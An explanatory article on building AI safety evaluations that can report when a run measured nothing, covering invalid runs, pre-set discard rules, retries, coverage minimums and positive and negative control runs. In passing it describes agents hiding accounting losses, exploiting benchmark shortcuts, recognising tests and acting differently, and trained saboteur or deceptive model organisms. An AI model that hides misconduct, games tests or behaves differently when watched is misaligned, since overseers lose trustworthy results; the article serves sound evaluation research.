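# Designing safety evaluations that can report that they measured nothing

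## When an evaluation run measures nothing

A safety evaluation is a test of an AI model that supports a claim about what harm the model could do or help someone do, or about how it tends to behave when it has a choice. AI developers run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run their own. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, point out that the major developers' safety frameworks tie security and deployment decisions to evaluation scores. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate any general-purpose model that presents systemic risk.

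Some evaluation runs produce a score without measuring anything about the model. One model may spend an hour trying to break into a server and fail, while another never gets a working connection to it. Both score zero, but only the first model's score is evidence of its skill. Evaluators who cannot tell these cases apart will eventually report that a model is harmless without knowing whether it is.

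### From instruction to pass rate

An imaginary evaluation of hacking skill includes a task that gives the model access to a web server with a security flaw. A secret string of characters, the flag, is hidden somewhere on the server, and the model is told to find and submit it. The task consists of that instruction, the server and the rule for success.

A language model by itself only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, which consists of prompts, tools and a control loop. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it in a terminal, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The harness is the software around this loop. It starts a fresh, isolated copy of the server for each attempt, records what happens and passes the submission to the grader, which can be code, a person or another model.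 In this task, the grader is a few lines of code that compare the submission with the true flag and return a score of 1 or 0.

A run is one attempt by one model at one task, from first instruction to score. The transcript is the record of the run, including the instructions, the model's messages, the tool calls and the tool outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent can finish by saying that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

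The vocabulary is not settled. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide an evaluation into much the same parts. They warn that the boundaries between the parts can be unclear, because benchmarks (published sets of tasks with solutions) often come with their own scaffold. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and a scaffold an "agent harness", so "harness" in other writing can mean either piece of software.

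A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so evaluators repeat each task. If the grader marks three of ten runs as passes, the pass rate is 30%. The headline figure is the average pass rate over all the tasks. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. The agent had ten runs at each challenge, 400 in all, with a terminal, a Python interpreter and up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per run. Reading 400 such transcripts takes a lot of work, and Kirgis and colleagues observe that benchmarks for agents typically report only the final passes and failures.

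In the transcripts of four of the seven imaginary failures, the model worked on the problem but followed a wrong lead. In two, the terminal returned the same error for every command, including commands that could not fail on a working machine. In the last, the model refused to help attack a server and stopped. The grader applied its rule correctly when it scored all seven runs zero, but only the first four zeros are evidence of whether the model can find the flag.

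### What makes a run valid

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (November 2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments and that people should interpret them as carefully as any other experiment. She asks two questions about them that come from her graduate school journal club: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? Experiments can rarely measure the thing of interest directly, so they record a stand-in under specific conditions. In her example, a high score on a multiple-choice benchmark may mean that a model knows the material or only that it can pick the right answer from a list. Similarly, spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help someone rescue a failed experiment. She thinks a clear account of what a test establishes makes its results more useful, rather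 than discrediting them, because it shows which further tests are worth running.

Her examples are about sound results that people stretch too far. Paskov and colleagues would treat this as a matter of external validity, the extent to which results can stand in for a model's behaviour outside the test. But sometimes the answer to her first question is simply "nothing". That is a failure of internal validity, which Paskov and colleagues define as the extent to which results represent the truth within the test setting and do not come from flaws in the method. Generalising carefully doesn't help with the two runs with the dead terminal, because they produced no finding to generalise.

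An evaluation run is valid if its outcome is evidence about the question the evaluators set out to answer, and invalid otherwise. "Evidence" here has its meaning from probability theory, where an outcome is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the necessary skill finds the flag in 60% of working runs, and a model without it does so in 2%. Their chances of failing are 40% and 98%, so each failure multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41. Ten independent failures divide those odds by about 7,800, which is strong evidence of inability. If the terminal is dead, the score is also 0 out of 10, but both models would fail every time, so the ratio is 1 and the odds are unchanged.

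The same test also catches misleading successes. If an engineer left the flag in a file the model can open, skilled and unskilled models will both submit it, so a score of 1 measures skill no better than the zeros from the broken terminal.

### Three possible results

A home antigen test for COVID-19 can report that it measured nothing, as the instructions for the *Status™ COVID-19 Antigen Rapid Test for Home Use* explain. Liquid from the swab moves along a strip, carrying antibodies attached to a coloured dye. At the test line, fixed antibodies hold the dye only if the sample contains protein from the virus. Further along, at the control line, different antibodies catch the dye whether or not the virus is present, so colour there shows that the reagents work and that enough liquid has flowed. Two lines mean a positive result, and a control line alone means a negative one. If there is no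 control line, the result is invalid and the user must start again with a new swab and a new device.

A strip with failed reagents looks the same at the test line as a strip from a healthy person, and only the control line distinguishes them. But the control line checks only part of the procedure. According to the instructions, poor swabbing can still give a wrong result, and a valid negative does not rule out infection.

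An evaluation can end in three ways. The evaluators may find the behaviour they were looking for, such as the model capturing the flag or doing something harmful. They may fail to find it with a test that was able to detect it. Or they may get a no-measurement result, a verdict that the evaluation supports no conclusion either way. Control runs, in which the evaluators know beforehand whether the behaviour or solution is present, can show whether the test works. A grader that returns only 1 or 0 cannot record a no-measurement result, so runs that measured nothing are usually scored 0.

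Some evaluators allow a third result besides safe and unsafe. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that handle files, web pages and messages in a simulated workplace where the researchers have planted a danger, such as a document containing malicious instructions. For each case, the researchers fix in advance which events count as unsafe, and they label the run Unsafe if any of them occurs. If none occurs, they check whether the records are good enough to support a verdict before calling the run Safe. If missing records or a breakdown prevent a verdict, they label the run Inconclusive. An agent's failure to complete its task does not by itself make a run Inconclusive.

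The order of those checks matters. An observation of the behaviour can stand even if the run later broke down, but its absence counts only after someone has confirmed that the test could have revealed it. The antigen test is stricter, since the result is void without a control line, whatever the test line shows. The stricter rule suits an evaluation when the fault could have produced the positive by itself. For example, a model could find the correct flag in a stray answer file, but a server crash would not reveal it.

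Content moderation has the same problem. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) proposes checking a platform's claimed accuracy against its own records of appeals. When a platform reverses a removal on appeal, using the original evidence and standard, it concedes that the removal was wrong, so the number of these reversals is a minimum for the number of errors. If that minimum is higher than the platform's declared acceptable error rate allows, the platform missed its target. A low count is much weaker evidence that the platform met its target, because users may have had little chance to appeal. The paper therefore asks the platform to settle beforehand when the check could have detected a problem, and to report the remaining cases as "uninformative rather than clean".

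### Why silence looks like safety

Safety evaluations fall into two broad kinds. A capability evaluation, such as the hacking task, tests what a model can do when it tries. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. So does the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which concludes that current methods assess both capabilities and propensities unreliably.

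In a capability evaluation, the alarming result is success at the task. A broken tool prevents success, so an equipment fault looks like the model's inability, which is the reassuring result. A fault can also produce a reassuring result in a propensity evaluation, where the alarming result is misconduct. Suppose an agent keeps a company's accounts, and evaluators plant a memo describing an easy way to hide a loss, then count how often the agent hides it. If the agent's search tool skips the folder containing the memo, or the agent thinks its job is to check spelling, the transcript will show no misconduct. The agent never faced the choice, but its record is as clean as that of an agent that understood it could hide the loss and decided not to.

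So in both kinds of evaluation, a run in which nothing happens gives the reassuring result, and many breakdowns produce exactly that kind of run. Some invalid runs err in the other direction. A leaked answer makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and a model that mistakes a realistic scenario for a game may do things it otherwise wouldn't. But people tend to read the transcript after a false alarm to find out what went wrong, and they don't have that reason to read it after a quiet run.

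Whether an event invalidates a run depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. When the model declined to attack the server, its hacking skill remained unknown, so the run is invalid as a test of capability. In a propensity evaluation of how often models refuse harmful requests, the same refusal is a valid result. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about token limits. A tight limit that cuts an agent off undermines a claim about its general ability to mount cyberattacks. If the evaluators only wanted to know how this model performs with this scaffold and token budget, the measurement is sound, but it is uncertain how far the result generalizes to other settings.

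Zhou and colleagues separate Safe runs in which the records confirm that the agent encountered the planted danger from those in which they do not, and they do not count the unconfirmed runs as defences. An unconfirmed run may still be informative about how often the whole system causes harm in that workplace, since overlooking a malicious document is one way to avoid causing harm, but it does not show whether the agent would resist the document after reading it.

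### Where invalid runs come from

The causes fall into four families. Faults are breakdowns outside the model, such as a dead terminal, an impossible task or a wrong answer in the grader. In refusals, the model, or a filter around it, declines the task or gives up before making a real attempt. In misread and recognised tests, the model misunderstands its instructions, or works out that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. In leaks and cheating, the model already has test material or answers, or raises its score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns about problems from all four families in its advice on debugging.

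Invalidity also arises at different levels, and the remedy depends on the level. Sometimes only one run is invalid, such as when a connection drops during one of ten runs at a task, and the evaluators can repeat that run.

Sometimes a fault makes a task impossible to pass. If the person who set up a hacking task mistyped the flag in the grader, every correct submission scores 0. Running the task more times only adds more zeros, which makes the problem worse because consistent failures look like a firm result. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model never passes a task in many runs, the most likely explanation is a broken task. It recommends that evaluators keep a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes every grader, to prove that the task can be passed.

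Sometimes a fault affects the whole evaluation. All 40 tasks may share a scaffold whose commands the model cannot format correctly, or the company that hosts the model may serve a degraded version of it, a risk on the Network's list. Anthropic notes that runs which fail because of one shared limitation, such as too little memory, are not independent of each other. The figure of 1/7,800 above assumes independence, so it does not apply to such runs. Ten failures with a single common cause may be no more informative than one, and if the cause lies in the equipment, they provide no information about the model. An evaluation can also become invalid without a common cause, when separate losses leave too few valid runs to answer the question. How many is too few depends on the claim and on the arithmetic of the missing runs. When too few remain, the pass rate, whether 30% or zero, is not a finding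 about the model, and the accurate verdict is a no-measurement result.

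## Deciding in advance which runs are invalid

Suppose an evaluator runs the imaginary hacking task 100 times and the model captures the flag in 20 runs. Reading the transcripts afterwards, the evaluator notices something odd in 30 of the 80 failures, such as a slow terminal or a half-hearted refusal, and in 8 of the 20 passes, where a file name may have given the model a hint. Keeping every run gives a pass rate of 20%. Discarding only the odd failures gives 20 out of 70, or 29%, and discarding only the odd passes gives 12 out of 92, or 13%. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 25%, which runs the evaluator discards determines whether the promise applies.

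Even honest evaluators look harder for faults in a result that surprises them, and in a hundred long transcripts they will usually find some. A rule set before the results are known removes most of their discretion over which runs to discard, provided it covers both passes and failures. An evaluator who searches only the failures for faults can raise the pass rate but never lower it. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, add that evaluators should freeze the rule before the test and report the cases it excluded next to the score.

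### The question comes before the rule

Evaluators can't write a rule for invalid runs until they define the target quantity, which is the exact rate they want to estimate, including the system and conditions it applies to. This definition determines how refusals count and therefore affects the pass rate.

Of the ten imaginary runs at the hacking task, the model passed three and refused one. The two with a dead terminal are invalid whatever the target. If the target is how often a customer could get the deployed product to break into the server, the refusal counts as a failure and the pass rate is 3 out of 8, or 38%. If the target is the underlying model's ability, the refusal is excluded and the rate is 3 out of 7, or 43%. Using the 43% figure means assuming that the model would have done about as well in the run it refused as in the others.

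The same choice arises for runs that hit a token limit. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) software for running evaluations, ends such a run early and scores whatever the agent has produced. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* warns that the score is nearly always "incorrect". The log records which limit stopped each run, so an evaluator measuring ability can find these scores and treat them separately.

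Sometimes a model other than the one being tested finishes a run. Anthropic's Claude 5 models come with safety classifiers, filters that can decline a request, and UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes an option that sends a declined request to another Claude model. The combined pass rate is the right measure for a product that does this for its customers. But if the evaluation is meant to measure the first model's skill, a run that another model finished is invalid, whether it passed or failed.

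### What drug trials do about interruptions

Drug regulators faced the same problem with patients who stop taking a drug, switch to another or die before the trial ends. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes drug-trial guidelines that regulators in many countries adopt. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, or E9(R1), calls these interruptions "intercurrent events". They happen after treatment starts and either change what later measurements mean or prevent them. The addendum calls a target quantity an "estimand".

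Bretz (2025) illustrates the need for the addendum with dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug. The discussion between the company and the US Food and Drug Administration was imprecise, and neither recognised that some of the "missing data" were not missing. For instance, if a patient's blood sugar stays too high, a doctor may add a second "rescue" drug. The later blood tests still exist, but whether the analysis should use them depends on whether the trial is meant to measure the effect of a policy of starting patients on the new drug or the effect of the drug by itself.

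ICH describes five strategies for such events. All of them have a counterpart when a model refuses a hacking task.

| Strategy | A patient takes a rescue drug | A model refuses a hacking task |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the later measurements as they are | Score the final result, whatever happened on the way |
| Composite variable | Count the rescue drug itself as a treatment failure | Count any refusal as a failure |
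| Hypothetical | Estimate the result without the rescue drug | Estimate the pass rate if the model had not refused |
| While on treatment | Use only the measurements before the rescue drug | Credit the steps the model finished before it refused |
| Principal stratum | Study patients who would never need the rescue drug | Study tasks that the model would never refuse |

If a model refuses, is asked again and then captures the flag, the treatment policy strategy scores the run as a pass and the composite variable strategy scores it as a failure. Both need only the record of the run. The hypothetical strategy is the one that matches a question about underlying ability, but it needs evidence from outside the run, such as results from a version of the model that does not refuse, and its answer is only as reliable as that evidence.

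ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data, which are measurements that would have been useful but nobody collected. A refusal is an intercurrent event because the model did something that the evaluator must interpret. A terminal that stops working produces missing data because the attempt the evaluator wanted to observe never took place.

ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted* summarises what drug trial teams must do after choosing a strategy. They fix the main analysis in advance, along with a sensitivity analysis that tests how far the result depends on its assumptions. They report how many intercurrent events of each kind occurred in each treatment group, and when. If they change the target quantity, they amend the protocol. An evaluator could similarly list refusals, crashes and cut-offs for each model, with the step at which each occurred.

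### From a failed run to a score

The protocol has to distinguish the agent's failures from infrastructure failures. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this in tests of agents on office work such as issuing refunds. A run counts as failed if the agent makes a wrong decision, sends a malformed tool call, breaks a rule or uses up its budget. A run is left unscored if an infrastructure failure, such as a broken connection to the model, persists after retries.

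UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* makes a similar distinction for unreadable output. If the tested model ignores the requested answer format, Inspect scores the answer as incorrect. If a grader model writes an unreadable verdict, the run gets no score, because the fault lies in the measuring instrument. The guide gives an example with four runs: one correct, one incorrect, one that stops with an error during scoring, and one with an unreadable verdict. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of 1 out of 2. If the third run had instead crashed while the model was working, and an optional setting to score unfinished runs had been on, accuracy would have been 1 out of 3.

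It is hard to decide whether a run is invalid when the agent causes the crash. For example, the agent may start a program that uses up the machine's memory and crashes the server the agent was attacking. One workable test is to run the task's reference solution under the same settings. If the solution finishes, a competent agent could have avoided the crash, so the run counts as a failure. If the solution also crashes, the machine was too small for the task, and the run is invalid.

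#### Validity before scores

Someone who already knows that a run failed will read its transcript differently, so the validity check should come before the score. For the evaluation as a whole, UK AISI's *Log Files* tells users to confirm that a log has the status "success" before they analyse it. This check can miss crashed runs. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, if a user scores crashed runs and switches off the error limit, the status will be "success" however many runs crashed.

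#### Retries

Repeating a run after a dropped connection is reasonable, but retries can bias the result. Suppose a model passes 30% of its runs, and in another 30% it takes a wrong turn that triggers a bug in the scaffold and crashes the run. Without the bug, all of the crashed runs would have failed. If the harness repeats every crashed run until it finishes cleanly, the pass rate rises to 0.30/0.70, or 43%, because the model gets another chance after a crash but not after an ordinary failure. Allowing one retry and scoring a second crash as a failure still gives 39%.

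UK AISI warns about this effect and advises users to check whether retried runs score significantly differently from the rest. Inspect makes this comparison possible by keeping the errors that led to each retry. But according to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, Inspect's mode for large batches retries a failed evaluation up to ten times by default and deletes the failed logs once a retry succeeds. An evaluator who wants to study the first attempts needs to turn the deletion off.

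Evaluators can also mark runs as invalid by hand. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes a function that does this and records the time, and can also record an author and a reason. Another function reverses the decision. In batch mode, Inspect then automatically retries any log that contains invalid runs. This is useful after a real fault, but otherwise it can bias the results. If a model passes half of its runs and an evaluator invalidates and reruns each failure once, the expected pass rate rises from 50% to 75%. A reader with access to the logs could notice the pattern, but the software doesn't check whether the reason for invalidating a run was good.

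Some steps should never run twice. Lin and colleagues allowed a limited number of retries after connection errors but never automatically repeated a "consequential action", one that changes something outside the conversation. If an agent issues a refund and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, an automatic retry might pay the customer twice. The transcript would then show a mistake made by the harness.

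The protocol needs a separate entry for refusals. UK AISI notes that Inspect can resend a request that the model refused, and that one of its built-in agents does so up to three times by default. With resending, the evaluation measures how often the model gives in to repeated requests rather than how often it agrees to a single one. Either may be worth knowing, but readers can't tell which was measured unless the report gives the number of retries.

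#### A minimum for coverage

Coverage is the share of planned runs that gave a valid, scored result. The protocol should set a minimum coverage below which the evaluators give no score. The right minimum depends on how much the missing runs could change the result, which evaluators can calculate using worst-case bounds. Inspect offers a simple version of this rule. By default, it stops the whole evaluation at the first error, but users can set it to allow a fixed number or share of errors, such as 10%.

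That limit counts only errors, which don't include unreadable verdicts from a grader model, or refusals unless the user chooses to treat them as errors. An evaluation could therefore lose half its runs to unreadable verdicts and stay within the limit. Inspect reports how many results went unscored, but it counts them after averaging the repeated runs of each task. If a task has one correct run and one unscored run, the average is 1.0 and the count of unscored results is zero. Evaluators who want to know what share of runs were scored have to compute it from the individual runs.

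### Three protocols in use

Lin and colleagues paired each of five models with two scaffolds and ran every pairing on 656 cases three times. They lost none of these 19,680 runs to infrastructure failures. Their rule of treating crashed runs as missing mattered more in the follow-up experiments, where they removed a record that an agent needed to justify an action and counted how often it acted anyway. A crashed run contains no action, so it could be mistaken for restraint. They scored 2,062 of the 2,073 planned runs in these experiments, or 99.5%. In the basic version, all 129 runs with the record removed finished, and the agents acted in 66 of them, so that finding does not depend on how missing runs are treated.

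Another of their comparisons tested whether agents judge a proposed action better when they receive the evidence than when they must look it up. Infrastructure failures left 194 of 1,980 planned runs unscored, so overall coverage was 90%. But 184 of the lost runs came from the two pairings that used Qwen3.8-Flash. For a fair comparison, each underlying task needed a score in all six of its versions, and each Qwen pairing had a full set for only one task out of 33. The researchers printed dashes in place of Qwen's accuracy and explained that a dash does not mean zero. Evaluators have to apply a coverage minimum to the data behind each result they report, because a minimum of, say, 80% applied to overall coverage would have let them report Qwen's accuracy on the basis of a single task.

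The same comparison shows how much the attribution rule can change a result. Claude Opus 5, running in Inspect, answered 94 of 99 questions correctly when it received the evidence and 72 of 99 when it had to look the evidence up, a gap of 22 percentage points. Lin and colleagues counted output in the wrong format as incorrect, which explains all 5 errors in the first condition and 24 of the 27 in the second. Excluding those outputs would change the scores to 94 out of 94 and 72 out of 75, and narrow the gap to 4 points. The researchers caution that the comparison partly measures how reliably a model follows the output format. Format errors should count when a product's answers feed into another program, but they mostly obscure the result when the evaluation is about judgement.

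In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) check whether runs are valid before grading any answers. Their agent answers business questions, such as why revenue changed, by querying a company's database. They run 50 questions three times on each of two configurations, Fast and Reasoning. The validity check covers crashes, login failures in the tool outputs, early refusals and answers without real data. Evaluators should discard or rerun a batch that fails it. Individual graders can also return "unknown", which lowers coverage but does not affect the pass rate.

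Reasoning passed the check. Fast failed it, refusing early in 73% of its runs and using real data in only 21%. Kolli and colleagues write that nobody should trust quality scores after such a failure, yet they print Fast's scores beside Reasoning's and discuss the improvements, including a rise from 29% to 93% in how appropriately the agent escalated questions. They are more careful with one of Fast's good results, noting that it made 3 implausible numerical claims to Reasoning's 16 partly because it gave fewer numerical answers.

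The check also mixes two target quantities, which are how useful Fast would be to the company's staff and how good its analysis is when it attempts the task. Only one of Fast's 150 runs had a hard error, so early refusals were the main sign of trouble. They are worth checking for because a broken login can cause them. But if the tools were working and the company wanted to measure usefulness, early refusals in 73% of runs are a valid and damning result. They make the runs invalid only if the company wanted to measure the quality of the analysis.

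Zhu and Chang have the strictest rule of the three. They planted faults in a simulated decision-making system and tested whether a monitoring method could detect them using only summary records of the system's behaviour. The system's own choices determine which situations arise, so a fault would leave no trace in the records if the system never entered the situation that the faulty component handles. The simulation had 24 components under three levels of demand, which made 72 combinations to test.

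The researchers divided the records for each combination into 15 batches. A batch supports a component if its support count, a measure of how much evidence it holds, is at least 12. They admitted a combination only if at least 14 of the 15 batches from the fault-free system supported it. Then they paired these batches with new ones and required both batches to reach 12 in at least 14 pairs. Checking the two sets separately would have been too lenient, because if each set had one failing batch and the two were in different pairs, only 13 pairs would be usable.

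The first rule admitted 55 of the 72 combinations and the second kept 54 of those, so a quarter of the planned combinations produced no score. When the planted faults touched nearly all of a component's traffic, the method detected them in all 54 admitted combinations, which is 100% of those with sufficient evidence and 75% of those planned. Zhu and Chang ask evaluators to publish both kinds of figure.

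They also warn against copying their thresholds, which they developed for one simulator. A strict admission rule makes the remaining scores more trustworthy, but refusals to score may cluster on components that see little traffic, leaving faults there systematically unexamined. This is a serious drawback in safety work, where the rare situation may be the dangerous one.

### Can a generous rule excuse a bad result?

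Any rule for discarding runs can be used to discard embarrassing ones. A developer whose agent hid losses in a test could claim that the agent had misunderstood the scenario. A team that wanted an impressive hacking score could blame failed runs on the terminal. Writing the rule in advance only partly prevents this, because people can still write a rule that is too generous. For example, agents may well hit more tool errors on harder tasks, so a neutral-sounding rule like "discard every run with a tool error" could make the test easier without anyone noticing.

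The people who decide whether a run is valid should not know its score, which model produced it or what result the sponsor hopes for, because any of these could bias their decision. Evaluators can remove names and scores, mix transcripts from several models and show each transcript only up to the suspected fault. This blinding will never be perfect, since a transcript that ends with the correct flag reveals its score. Automatic checks for faults such as dropped connections avoid the problem because they apply the same test to every run.

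Lin and colleagues' audit of their benchmark gives some idea of how often blinded readers agree. Two annotators independently assessed 120 cases, at first without seeing the official labels. They agreed in 96% of cases on whether the evidence supported the agent's action, but in only 87% of judgements on whether the agent had established a particular fact. A third annotator settled the disagreements. The annotators were judging evidence, not deciding which runs to discard, but the tasks are similar enough to suggest that careful readers will disagree on a noticeable minority of runs. A protocol should therefore name someone to settle those disagreements.

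Publishing the rule lets outsiders see whether it is generous, and publishing the analysis with and without the disputed runs lets them see whether that generosity affects the result. Lin and colleagues ran both analyses for one task that a pilot had shown to be ambiguously worded. They kept the task and its original label in the main analysis, then repeated the analysis without it. The direction of the result stayed the same for all eight pairings that had enough data, although one confidence interval now touched zero. Critics have little reason to argue about the rule if both analyses lead to the same decision. If the decisions differ, the conclusion depends on discarding those runs, and blinding will not make it secure.

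Rules set in advance also miss faults that nobody foresaw. During an audit before their final evaluation, Lin and colleagues found that their grader had rejected four valid runs because it mishandled dates. They fixed the grader and repeated the audit, including 50 deliberately bad examples that it still had to reject, before running the final evaluation. A fault found after the results are in is harder to handle fairly. Evaluators can amend the protocol openly, as is done in drug trials, with a date and a reason, apply the new rule to every run, and keep the original analysis beside the revised one.

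## Control runs that show whether a test could detect anything

Rules about invalid runs help only when a fault leaves a trace that someone can look for. A test can finish every run without an error and still be unable to detect the behaviour it is meant to detect. Evaluators can check for this with control runs. The behaviour or solution is present in a positive control, so a working test must detect it, and absent in a negative control, so a working test must not report it.

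Suppose the imaginary bookkeeping agent is given the planted memo about hiding a loss, and the grader flags none of 30 runs. The evaluators then tell the same model to hide the loss in ten more runs and send those transcripts to the same grader. If the grader flags most of the ten, the 30 clean runs are evidence about the agent. If it flags none, it may be checking the wrong ledger, and the 30 runs would have looked clean even if the agent had hidden the loss every time.

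| | Behaviour found in the tested model | Behaviour not found in the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive control detected** | The model shows the behaviour, provided the negative control stayed clean | Evidence that the behaviour is absent or rare under the test conditions |
| **Positive control missed** | Someone must confirm each case by hand, and the measured rate is probably too low | No-measurement result |

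A false entry that a person can see in the ledger remains a finding even if the test missed its positive control. The negative control protects against false alarms. If the grader also flags honest bookkeeping, its flags don't show that the agent hid anything.

### Assay sensitivity

The idea comes from drug trials. ICH's guideline E10 defines "assay sensitivity" as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. ICH endorsed the guideline in July 2000, and the US regulator, the FDA, issued it as guidance. Assay sensitivity matters most when a company tries to prove that a new drug works by showing that it does about as well as an established one. The two drugs will look alike if both work, but also if neither had any effect in that trial. Similar results are therefore evidence for the new drug only if the established one worked in that trial.

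A trial designed to show that a drug beats a placebo is less exposed to this mistake, because if it lacks assay sensitivity, it finds no difference and the company doesn't get the result it wanted. When a trial is designed to show similarity, finding no difference is the result the company wants. E10 extends the warning to safety measurements. When a trial is meant to show that a drug adds no risk, the critical question is whether it could have revealed a difference if there had been one. The same question applies to an AI evaluation that finds no dangerous behaviour.

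E10 prefers control groups drawn from the same population as the test group and treated over the same period. It calls comparison with general impressions of how patients usually fare "particularly treacherous". For an evaluation, this means running the controls in the same batch as the real runs, with the same scaffold, limits and grader. A control that passed last month is poor evidence if an engineer has reconfigured the server since.

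The guideline also recommends using more than one kind of control where possible, such as a placebo and an established drug in the same trial. If the established drug beats the placebo, the result shows that the trial had assay sensitivity, so researchers don't have to assume it. Using both positive and negative controls in an evaluation can show its sensitivity in the same way.

### Controls for tasks and graders

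The simplest controls in a capability evaluation are a reference solution, which must pass (the positive control), and an agent that does nothing, which must fail (the negative control). In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present an Agentic Benchmark Checklist that covers both. Under the checklist, an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the skill in question, and the grader should award a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven, flaws in the grading of seven, and shortcomings in how all ten reported results.

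The checklist recommends an automatic solver for each task, similar to the reference solutions that Anthropic advises evaluators to keep. Tasks can stop working after a benchmark is released. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, includes tasks on live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined its Chrome section, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks, which lowered a leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. A solver that passed those tasks at release would now fail them, so evaluators should run it again each time they use the benchmark.

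The do-nothing agent exposed a flaw in τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service for an airline and a retailer. Some of the customers' requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The do-nothing agent passes these tasks because it returns only empty replies and so never changes the database. They make up 38% of the airline section and 6% of the retail section, so the agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, above the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

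Evaluators need to interpret this control differently in propensity evaluations, because an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on any test that counts only misconduct. They should also report how often the agent did its legitimate work, such as closing the month's accounts correctly.

Graders also need controls, because they can accept wrong work. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If a grader tests a relu program only on negative numbers, a broken program that always returns zero will pass. An evaluator can discover this by submitting the broken program on purpose. The tests in KernelBench, which grades code for graphics processors, were also too narrow. They varied the numbers in the inputs but not the inputs' shapes or memory layouts, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated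 the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

The most useful planted faults are near misses. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, includes an attack in which the attacker makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the command SLEEP, but that word can appear in the log without any pause. As a result, the grader overestimated performance by 32.5%. A request that contained the word but caused no pause would have been a good negative control.

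Researchers found another fault in CVE-Bench during trial runs, when agents succeeded suspiciously often at one type of attack. The agents were supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but they could also reach that server directly from the same network. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers closed this shortcut.

Tests that are hard to pass also need positive controls. *SteerCheck* (2026) audits activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs. To pass, a steering method has to beat several kinds of random alteration. If every method failed, readers couldn't tell whether the methods were useless or the audit was impossible to pass. The researchers therefore chose a language-steering control and a second, weaker comparison in advance. Three of the four planned tests passed, across two families of models, which shows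 that the audit can be passed, but none of the three held up under a more conservative analysis.

### Controls for misconduct

To check whether a test can detect misconduct, evaluators need a model that misbehaves. They can instruct an ordinary model to misbehave or train one to do so. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends training models that pursue sabotage or deception ("model organisms") and testing whether a developer's whole system of monitoring and safeguards detects them. It notes that Anthropic already does this with overt saboteurs and deceptive models.

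Instructing a model to misbehave takes fewer resources, and the control can then use the same model as the real test. But evaluators have to remove the instruction from the transcript before grading, or the grader may react to it instead of the behaviour. The model may also refuse to misbehave, in which case the run is no longer a positive control and a clean verdict from the grader would be correct. Evaluators should therefore confirm by other means, such as inspecting the ledger, that the misconduct took place.

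A positive control tests only the parts of the evaluation that it passes through. Giving the grader a doctored transcript checks only the grader. A full run with an instructed model also checks the tools and the harness, but it can still miss a fault in the scenario. If the bookkeeping agent's search tool skips the memo, a model told to hide the loss can still hide it, so the control passes. Evaluators need to check separately that the agent opened the memo in the real runs.

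A harmless version of the scenario can serve as the negative control. The evaluators keep the company, the ledger and the tools, but replace the tempting memo with one about ordinary accounting. If the grader raises as many flags as before, something other than the temptation is causing them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends a similar check before claiming that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers should first confirm that test-like wording doesn't change the answers on a benign task. If it does, the wording may have a general effect that has little to do with safety.

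In a capability evaluation, a harmless version of the task can serve as a positive control for the equipment. An evaluator might ask the hacking agent to read an ordinary file on the same server through the same terminal, which would expose a dead connection.

### How many control runs are enough

Suppose that, when a test is working properly, it catches planted behaviour in 80% of runs. The probability of exactly *k* catches in ten independent control runs is

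C(10, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of ten. Adding the probabilities for zero, one, two and three catches gives 0.00086, or about 0.09%. If the evaluators get three catches or fewer, they should presume that the test is broken and withhold any negative finding.

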